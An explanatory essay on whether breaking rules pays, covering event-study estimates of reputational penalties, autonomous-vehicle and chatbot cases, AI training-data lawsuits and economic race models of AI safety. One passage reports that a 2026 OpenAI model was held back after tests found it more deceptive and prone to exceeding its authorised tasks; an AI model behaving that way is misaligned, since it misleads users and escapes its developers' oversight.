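Suppose a company is worth $1,000 million, with an α of zero and a β of 1.2. Newspapers report that it has cheated its customers, and its shares fall 9.2 percent on a day when the market falls 1 percent. The market explains 1.2 percentage points of that, so the abnormal return is −8 percent, or a loss of $80 million. If investors expect a $15 million fine and $10 million in compensation, the remaining $55 million is the reputational penalty. It reflects customers who will leave, suppliers who will want better terms and lenders who will charge more.

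If the company overstated its profits, part of the fall only corrects a share price that was too high. The company would have lost that part even if its reputation had not suffered. If the correction comes to $20 million, the remaining $35 million is the reputational penalty.

Researchers estimate reputational loss by subtracting other costs from the fall in a company's market value. The estimate therefore includes any cost they fail to subtract, such as lawyers' bills or the profits of a business the company has to give up. Those lost profits can be large for a firm whose lead depends on breaking a rule. If Napster had been listed, its shares would have collapsed when the court ordered it to block the record companies' songs. Researchers using an event study might have attributed most of that loss to reputation, although Napster's users liked it as much as ever.

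### False accounts

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Justice Department began against firms for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002.

Such a case usually emerges over several years, as the company admits a problem, an investigation becomes public, regulators file charges and shareholders sue. The share price fell by 25 percent on average on the day of the first bad news, and by 13 percent at the first word of federal involvement. Karpoff and colleagues added up the abnormal returns on all the dates they could identify. For the 384 firms with enough data, the losses averaged 38 percent of market value and totaled $152.5 billion.

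| Part of the loss | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators' fines | $5.0 billion | 3% |
| Settlements with shareholders | $8.6 billion | 6% |
| Correction of inflated share prices | $37.4 billion | 25% |
| Reputational penalty (the remainder) | $101.5 billion | 67% |

To estimate the correction, they multiplied each firm's largest asset write-off during the case by the usual ratio of market value to book value in its industry. Many write-offs have nothing to do with fraud, so this method probably overstates the correction and understates the reputational penalty.

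A few enormous frauds dominate these totals. The mean loss was $397 million and the median only $21 million, although the median firm still lost about 30 percent of its value. For 78 of the 384 firms, the remainder was zero or negative, so the method detected no reputational penalty. Firms that spent on research or had large intangible assets tended to lose proportionately more from reputational damage. The evidence for this is fairly weak, but the pattern makes sense because such firms depend on promises that are hard to write into a contract.

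These figures give a rough estimate of how much of its value the whole firm keeps. A company worth 100 before the news would be worth 62 afterwards. About 9 of the lost 38 had never been real, so the company kept 62 out of 91, or roughly two-thirds of its true value. The actual share is probably lower, because 190 of the 384 firms failed or left the stock market while their cases were open, and the study could not count their later losses.

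When a fraud came out, the firm lost each dollar of inflated value and about three more. Inflating the accounts would therefore benefit shareholders only if the firm got away with it more than three times in four. Karpoff and colleagues found that the number of enforcement cases was 40 percent of the number of firms that corrected their published accounts. They call this a very rough guide to the chance of detection, and it leaves out frauds that nobody corrected. An owner who sells before the news comes out can keep the gain, as Ranbaxy's Singh brothers did for several years.

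The study is a good guide to what happens when investors learn that a company has lied to them. But false accounts seldom get a company into a market early, so the study is of little use for predicting what an unlicensed taxi service should expect.

### Customers, investors and outsiders

One explanation for these large losses is that the firm depends on doing business with its victims. Customers and investors who discover that a firm has cheated them can leave or demand better terms, but people living downstream of a polluting factory usually have no business to take away. If this explanation is right, misconduct that harms only third parties should cost a firm little beyond its legal penalties.

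Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015) tested this in Britain in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*. At the time, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally announced a case only after finishing it, and stated the penalty in the same announcement. Shareholder lawsuits hardly existed. Investors therefore learned about the misconduct and its legal cost on the same day, which makes the reputational loss much easier to isolate than in the American cases.

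Of 341 cases announced between 2001 and January 2011, 83 involved listed companies. The researchers kept 40 of these and dropped the rest, mostly because the news had leaked early. The table shows the average percentage change in the firms' market value from the day before the announcement to the day after.

| Victims | Cases | Change in share price | Fine and compensation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
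| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.31% | −2.31% |
| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | +0.43% |
| All | 40 | −1.68% | 0.27% | −1.41% |

Offences against customers or investors included selling people unsuitable financial products and telling the market bad news late. Third-party offences included weak controls against money laundering and trades meant to move a share price. The small gains in the third-party row are indistinguishable from zero. Fines alone were slightly larger for third-party offences, so lenient fines do not explain why those firms had no measurable loss.

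Armour and colleagues put the reputational loss at nearly nine times the fines, but it is only about five times fines and compensation together. They also checked whether this loss could instead be profit forgone from a business the firm had to stop. Offences that had clearly raised profits cost firms no more than the others, so lost profit is probably not the explanation, although this check covered only 25 cases.

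Pollution is a purer example of third-party harm. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' shares fell by about as much as the legal penalties would explain. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and first reports of an allegation cut share prices by 1.69 percent over two days. Without the cases that became public only at settlement, the reputational part was about a fifth of the loss, too little to distinguish from zero.

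Two of the study's results are harder to explain. Where the penalties were known, they averaged 2.26 percent of the firm's value, but its shares had fallen by only 0.62 percent. Investors may have already known about some of the pollution, in which case the share price had fallen before the first newspaper report and the study did not measure that fall. The size of the fall also depended on the fine and not on the cost of cleaning up, although the average clean-up cost $93.6 million and the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million. If investors were only adding up expected bills, the clean-up should have mattered more.

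However, the main result held up when Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original cases and on newer ones. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and the reputational penalty was insignificant in both periods.

### How far to trust the pattern

The British study is the only one of these that directly compares both kinds of victim, but it has just 14 third-party cases, so it could easily miss a small penalty. The pattern still held when the researchers put back most of the cases they had dropped, which raised the sample to as many as 80.

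The evidence that markets punish third-party harm lightly is stronger than the evidence that they punish harm to customers severely. A firm that loses 2.31 percent keeps nearly all its value, and that average covers harm to investors as well as customers. The 38 percent loss for false accounts is the sum of falls over several years, in cases serious enough to ruin many of the firms. The British firms were worth more than £23 billion on average, so most of the offences probably concerned a small part of the business. Armour and colleagues also mention a 2015 study by Haslem, Hutton and Smith, which covered many kinds of corporate lawsuits and found smaller reputational losses than earlier work.

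Public anger on social media seems to lower share prices only slightly. According to Mirova, Maxime Nicolas and colleagues analysed 114 million tweets from 2016 to 2022 about the large American companies in the S&P 100 index. When criticism suddenly surged on days without a news report of a controversy, share prices fell by an extra 0.29 percent, mostly in response to criticism about social issues and company governance.

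The pattern helps explain why Binance kept so many customers after pleading guilty. Its weak controls against money laundering mostly harmed people who had never used the exchange. It is less clear how the pattern applies to a free service such as Facebook, whose paying customers are advertisers. Users who feel wronged could hurt the company by leaving, but advertisers have lost nothing and have little reason to object.

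If customers and investors do not punish firms for harming third parties, only the law can, so Armour, Mayer and Polo argue in a VoxEU column that regulators should set much higher penalties for such harm. But Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, argues that people judge a wrongdoer partly by the penalty it could expect. Breaking a rule despite a heavy expected fine may look worse than breaking one that officials barely enforce, so a higher fine could change the reputational penalty too. The British data show no link between the size of the payment and the reputational loss, but 40 cases may be too few to reveal one.

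### When a rival is caught

Volkswagen's emissions cheating harmed both customers and outsiders. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during them. On the road the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which harm anyone who breathes them. Buyers had paid for "clean diesel" cars that were not clean. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days.

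Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, measured how the Volkswagen emissions scandal affected other German carmakers, such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz, in the United States. They compared the change in those companies' sales with the change at carmakers from other countries, and found that the scandal cut the other German makers' annual sales by 34.6 percent. They then used a model of car buyers' choices to express the effect in dollars. On average, buyers valued the other German cars at $2,057 less than before.

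People who avoided German cars presumably bought American, Japanese or Korean ones, so some of Volkswagen's competitors probably gained. But the competitors most like Volkswagen lost whether or not they had cheated, so a carmaker that had paid for proper pollution controls could not count on a reward when the fraud came out. Buyers may have been partly right to suspect other German carmakers. Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed in 2020 to pay $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it had also cheated on diesel emissions, though it denied the allegations.

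Such spillovers give careful firms a reason to keep similar firms honest, but also a reason not to expose one that has already cheated. Mylan had more to gain from exposing other generic drug makers because it was losing sales to them.

Rivals respond more aggressively in medical devices. Ball, Macher and Stern (2019), in *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, matched FDA approvals of new devices between 2003 and 2015 with recalls of devices that could injure patients. They then estimated how a recall changed the time until a firm's next new device. A firm's own recall delayed its next device, mainly in the product line that had failed. After a competitor's recall, firms brought out minor new devices sooner across the whole medical specialty, such as heart devices, and not only in the line where the competitor had failed.

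Guidant, a maker of implantable defibrillators, recalled several of its best-selling models in 2005 after patients died, and later pleaded guilty to withholding safety information about some of the devices from the FDA. It did not apply for approval of another new defibrillator for six years after the recall, while its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new models in quick succession. Boston Scientific bought Guidant in 2006, which may have lengthened the gap.

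Most recalls involve no such misconduct. The study measured new devices, not sales, so it shows that competitors tried to take advantage of the recalls but not whether they took the lead. A compliant successor needs to have a product ready when the leader runs into trouble, and the minor devices that came out faster were the kind the FDA clears because they are similar to an existing product.

The two studies may have found different results because buyers learned different things. Car buyers seem to have treated Volkswagen's fraud as evidence about German cars in general. Doctors probably saw a faulty defibrillator mainly as evidence about its manufacturer, and patients still needed a defibrillator from some manufacturer.

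### What share prices leave out

A share price reflects a company's expected earnings rather than its market position. Volkswagen's emissions scandal eventually cost it more than €30 billion, so investors had good reason to sell. But the company sold more vehicles in 2016 than in 2015 and overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker, so the fall in its share price did not mean it had lost its lead.

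The method also depends on the news surprising investors. When newspapers reported Facebook's $5 billion FTC penalty in July 2019, the company's shares rose. Facebook had told investors three months earlier to expect a penalty of up to that amount. An event study of that day alone would suggest that the fine had made the company more valuable.

Event studies cover only firms whose misconduct became public, so the average loss overstates the expected cost of breaking a rule, possibly by a lot where detection is poor. None of these studies can reliably estimate the chance of getting caught.

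Event studies leave out organisations without listed shares. Wehrly noted in *Environmental violations, optimal deterrence, and reputational costs* that towns and cities often turned up as polluters in the search for newer cases, and that the study had to exclude them. Event studies also miss most of the companies that matter for early leads, for the same reason. Purdue, Binance and Character.AI had no listed shares when their misconduct came out, and Uber had none during its 2017 scandals.

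Private investments offer a crude substitute. In January 2018 a group led by SoftBank bought existing Uber shares at a price that valued the company at about $48 billion, about 30 percent less than in its previous funding round. The scandals probably explain part of the discount. But Uber was also losing billions of dollars a year, and sellers of private shares often have to accept a lower price because buyers are scarce. Without a daily price or an index of similar start-ups, nobody can separate these causes the way an event study would.

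## Observed so far in AI: driverless cars, chatbots and training data

Investors valued Uber's driverless-car unit at $7.25 billion in April 2019, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. Uber sold the unit in December 2020 on terms that implied a value of about $4 billion. Most AI businesses are too young to have even that much of a record, and a firm that leads in late 2026 may not lead a year later.

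### Uber and Cruise

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving test cars in San Francisco without the state's testing permit. The permit cost $150, and 20 other companies already held one. Uber argued that its cars didn't need a permit because an employee sat behind the wheel. California revoked the cars' registrations within a week, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them.

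In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car whenever its own software was driving. It had also cut the crew from two employees to one, who was watching a television show on a phone.

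Uber stopped testing for nine months after the crash. When it later sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up, it also had to invest $400 million in Aurora, and received about a quarter of the company in return. The crash cannot explain the unit's whole fall in value, because the unit was losing roughly half a billion dollars a year and the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for Uber's ordinary rides.

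The shortcuts had not put Uber ahead either. *The New York Times* reported that before the crash its cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by the human driver. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was averaging about 5,600 miles in California.

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, came much closer to leading. In June 2022 it became the first company that California allowed to charge for driverless rides. By autumn 2023 it had about 400 driverless cars and was expanding into several other cities.

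On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The software mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. In meetings with regulators the next day, Cruise tried to show a video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and nobody from the company mentioned the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings.

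California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise then stopped its cars nationwide, lost its chief executive and dismissed about a quarter of its staff. It paid $112,500 to the state and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The next month GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis.

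The fines came to about $2 million, a trivial sum for GM. The suspension hurt Cruise far more, and Cruise kept almost none of its lead. GM said it gave up because of the time and money that expansion would take and the growing competition. Cruise was already losing billions of dollars a year, so GM might have given up even without the crash. But competition had grown partly because Cruise's main rival had San Francisco to itself for more than a year.

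### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo fits the definition of a compliant successor better than any other AI firm. It began as a Google project in 2009 and did not offer the general public rides without a human driver until October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. It kept its California permits when Cruise lost its own.

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard 2026). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger 2026) lists 13 metropolitan areas where Waymo operates and gives Bloomberg's fleet estimates, which total at least 3,600 cars, with somewhat under 60 percent of the cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If cars elsewhere are about as busy, Waymo provides roughly 600,000 rides a week nationwide, though newer cities are probably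 quieter. Nearly half the miles its cars drive in California carry no passenger, so a large market share may not yet mean a profit.

Waymo's caution has limits. In December 2025 it recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had illegally passed stopped school buses.

Tesla took a different kind of risk by letting customers try unfinished "Full Self-Driving" software on public roads from 2020, with the owner responsible for supervising it. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 death involving its older Autopilot system, and Tesla said it would appeal. Elon Musk, its chief executive, predicted in 2019 that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car.

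By August 2026 the Austin cars appeared to be running without those employees, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. Tesla's count of miles without a supervisor in the car rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by early September (James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That autumn its cars covered more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week, and Musk declared victory. But Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week nationally (Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). The same day, Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

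In December 2026 Tesla reported a total of 10 million autonomous miles, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla's figure may include miles driven with a supervisor. Waymo has 20 times as many miles in total but adds only seven times as many each week, so Tesla is catching up in relative terms. Selling half-finished software for years gave Tesla data and customers, but so far it has not given Tesla the lead in self-driving cars.

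Money explains part of Waymo's success. Alphabet backed it, and in February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. But Cruise also had plenty of money from GM. After October 2023, Cruise lacked both permission to drive and an owner willing to fund it while it earned that permission back.

### Character.AI

Character.AI was founded to release the kind of chatbot that a larger company would not. Noam Shazeer, a co-founder, left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had developed, Quartz reported. He also said publicly that Google had become too timid about AI (PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder*). By March 2023 investors valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

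Character.AI's head start faded before any family sued. Bigger rivals moved into its market about a year after its peak, Huang wrote in The Information. About 30 of Character.AI's 130 employees left with the founders in the August 2024 deal with Google. Investors received $88 a share, roughly two and a half times the price in the last funding round, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Character.AI stopped developing its own models and relied on free ones from other companies.

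Two months later Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months in intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. The app had been popular with children from the start, and the company had described it as safe for users aged 13 and over. After the lawsuit, reporters at Futurism found many chatbots on the site devoted to suicide. One tried to talk them out of calling a crisis line, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

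In October 2025 Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day (Fortune, 2025). Minors made up about 10 percent of its 20 million users, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* said age limits should have been part of the original release. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families in January 2026.

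Character.AI filed for bankruptcy nine months later, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). He also filed a sworn declaration in court, which makes it possible to weigh those causes. In August 2026 the company took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and about $2.5 million from advertising, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month (Rijo, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, 2026). From January to August it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on pay and benefits (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026).

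Computing and pay therefore cost about $9.5 million a month, while revenue was $5.3 million in August. Character.AI would have lost more than $4 million a month even if it had spent nothing on lawyers. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company described its business in its filings as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

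But many AI companies lose money and survive by raising more. In 2025 Character.AI was discussing a new investment of several hundred million dollars at a valuation above $1 billion, according to *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* by Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau. According to the declaration, as summarised by Rijo, the lawsuits and regulators drove investors away. The harm to children may therefore have hurt the company mostly by cutting off its funding, although investors also had reason for doubt because its founders had left and it no longer built its own models.

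The winning bid for Character.ai's app and ongoing business included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. State attorneys general counted 2.1 million American accounts belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré), and the company says none of them will go to the buyer.

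Shazeer and his co-founder may still lose some of what they gained. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names both of them personally as defendants, along with the company. A judgment against them could take money that the bankruptcy can't. Shazeer has since joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

No careful rival clearly took Character.AI's place. Character.AI still had about 12 million monthly users in 2026, and many people who want a chatbot for companionship now use a general one such as ChatGPT. OpenAI has faced similar accusations, including a lawsuit filed in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility and added parental controls. The lawsuits didn't stop it from raising money, probably because companion chats were a small part of its business.

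### Pirated books and other training data

Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, and much of the best text is in copyrighted books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors, Judge William Alsup described how Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It could have bought them, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later bought millions of printed books and scanned them.

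In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work wilfully copied, so a trial could have ruined Anthropic. The company settled in August. Under terms made public in September, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The authors' lawyers called it the largest copyright recovery in history.

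The settlement did not require Anthropic to withdraw any model. A week after news of it broke, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The payment was less than 1 percent of that valuation, which more than doubled within six months. Copyright owners could take Napster offline because copying was its service, but a language model keeps working after its developer deletes the books. Authors can therefore get money from the developer but have little power over its market position.

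Other developers have had mixed results in court.

| Developer | Claim | Result | Effect on its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross Intelligence | Copied legal summaries from Thomson Reuters to build a rival search tool | Judge rejected fair use in February 2025 | Had closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the case |
| Meta | Trained on pirated books | Judge ruled for Meta in June 2025, citing the authors' weak evidence of lost sales | None visible |
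| Stability AI | Trained on Getty's photographs | British court rejected most of the case in November 2025 | Little; it already had financial trouble |
| Udio | Trained on recorded music | Settled with Universal in October 2025 | Stopped letting users download songs |
| Suno | Trained on recorded music | Settled with Warner in November 2025; other labels kept suing | Raised $250 million that month |
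| OpenAI | Trained on newspapers and books | Sued by *The New York Times* in 2023, then by many others | None visible |

Only Ross closed. It was a small company that, much like the video site Veoh, ran out of money years before a judge ruled. Udio, which had been competing with Suno on nearly equal terms, survived but had to change its product.

The Justice Department has also sided with OpenAI, arguing in a court filing that training on copyrighted writing does not break federal law, Bot Mutiny reported. If judges agree, much of what these companies did will have been legal, although Alsup treated downloading pirated copies as a separate question.

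Adobe took a cautious approach with Firefly, an image generator it promoted as trained on licensed pictures and pictures no longer under copyright. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5 percent of Firefly's training images had come from other AI generators, including Midjourney, which faced copyright suits. Many people used Firefly in Adobe's programs, but it did not displace the generators whose makers had simply collected pictures from the internet.

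### ChatGPT and the companies that waited

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and called it a research preview. Google had announced a comparable system, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. CNBC reported that Google executives told employees in December 2022 that mistakes would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Anthropic had finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly because it feared setting off a race, according to *TIME*.

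OpenAI broke no clear rule by releasing ChatGPT, but it took a risk that Google and Anthropic had declined. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Microsoft announced an investment in OpenAI that month, reportedly of $10 billion. Google and Anthropic opened their chatbots to the public in March, less than four months after ChatGPT. Google's demonstration of its chatbot contained a factual error, and its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

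ChatGPT was an early leader but not the first mover. Meta released its BlenderBot chatbot in August 2022, and Character.AI opened its test version that September. Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta also offered Galactica, a model for scientific writing, but it took the public demonstration down after three days because the model produced convincing nonsense. Meta gained nothing from moving sooner than OpenAI because its products were worse.

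More than three years later, OpenAI still had the most popular chatbot. It reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026, while Google reported 750 million monthly users for its Gemini app. Not everyone who uses an app in a given month uses it every week, so the real gap was wider than the difference between these figures. OpenAI's head start of under four months seems to have mattered more than would be expected from the older product studies, probably because people came to call any chatbot "ChatGPT".

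In sales to businesses, however, OpenAI appears to have lost its lead. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of company spending on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent and Google's from 7 to 21. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, so its estimates should be read with some caution. By April 2026 Anthropic was reporting sales at a rate of more than $30 billion a year, and OpenAI had reported about $2 billion a month, or about $24 billion a year. The two count sales made through cloud companies differently, which could be enough to reverse their order.

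Anthropic also had the strongest publicly available model in November 2026. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Anthropic and Google lost the consumer market, or at least first place in it, by waiting in 2022, but they could still compete. Amodei later told *TIME* that holding Claude back was probably the right decision, but not a clear-cut one.

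Google and Anthropic caught up mainly for reasons other than caution. Google designs its own chips and could put Gemini in front of the people who already used its search engine and phones. Anthropic's founders had led much of OpenAI's research before they left, and Amazon and Google gave the company billions of dollars and access to chips. Anthropic's growth came largely from models that were unusually good at writing software. Some business customers may also have preferred a supplier with a reputation for care, but nobody has measured how many.

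Moving fast with weak safeguards has not been enough to take the lead either. Around the start of 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, let users make sexualised pictures of real women and of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. Grok stayed well behind ChatGPT in users. SpaceX bought xAI weeks later at a valuation of $250 billion, but Musk controlled both companies, so the price is poor evidence of what the scandal cost xAI.

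### Two models held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a strong model in 2026, when both were already among the leaders. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Those organisations used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. About nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

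Anthropic lost whatever other customers would have paid for the model in those weeks. It could wait because it was ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judged the model to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic also had the top-ranked public model that November, so the rankings show no lasting harm from the delay. Safety may not have been the only motive, since a very large model is expensive to run and Anthropic was short of chips for much of the year.

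On 28 September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so its next flagship model came two to six weeks later than planned.

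The missing model probably cost OpenAI little. If it lost 5 percent of its sales for six weeks, the loss was about $150 million at its spring 2026 rate of about $2 billion a month. That is a tenth of what Anthropic agreed to pay for the books it pirated. The 5 percent is a guess, and the loss would be larger if business customers who switched to a competitor in October stayed there. OpenAI ranked second when it returned, but GPT-6.1 Astra might not have ranked any higher.

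Neither delay was long enough to show how far a long one would set a company back. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November that the length of software task the models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a company that waits six weeks falls behind by about a third, and one that waits a year falls behind by a factor of ten. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to stop training stronger models if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors went ahead.

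## Models and experiments: what the AI race rewards

Whether Kaplan is right depends on what a lab's competitors would do if it stopped. Economists study such problems with race models, which are mathematical models where rivals competing for a prize choose between speed and safety. In these models, a careful firm's chance of leading depends on how careful its rivals are, a factor missing from the earlier calculation of whether breaking a rule pays.

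### Why more rivals can mean less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

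Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that expects to earn almost nothing once a rival dominates the market is in much the same position as a team with e close to 1, even if it bears the rival no ill will.

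Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

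s = μ / (e·n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Adding rivals lowers safety because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often.

The effect can be large. The table applies the model's formulas to a race with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
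| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak will take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay in front. Adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. When μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

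The pressure in this model comes from the value of finishing first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), argue that this value may be small, because a company that enters later can use the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules. If so, they write, companies have less reason to race to the bottom on safety. They also doubt that AI development has a finishing line. Without one, companies race to stay ahead, and a company with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

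OpenAI's record with consumers and businesses suggests that an early lead in AI has some value but is hard to keep. A lab may still cut corners on safety if it believes, even wrongly, that the first to build a much stronger AI will win everything.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper by Texas A&M University economist Gan, tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI development. It models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Three equal labs each divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. A catastrophe at any one lab destroys the value of all three.

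In Gan's main example, racing labs spend half their computing power on stronger models, the period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the probability falls to 6 percent.

Racing labs go faster for two reasons. First, each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because its rivals bear the rest. Second, the labs compete for a commercial prize, which makes up half of what they together stand to win. A lab that arrives a year ahead of one rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win the prize.

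To compare the two forces, Gan asks how much danger one month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. For a racing lab the answer is

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent. A racing lab therefore refuses a month's delay unless it cuts the cumulative danger by about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule the labs would accept the delay for a cut of only 0.25 points, because waiting together changes nobody's odds.

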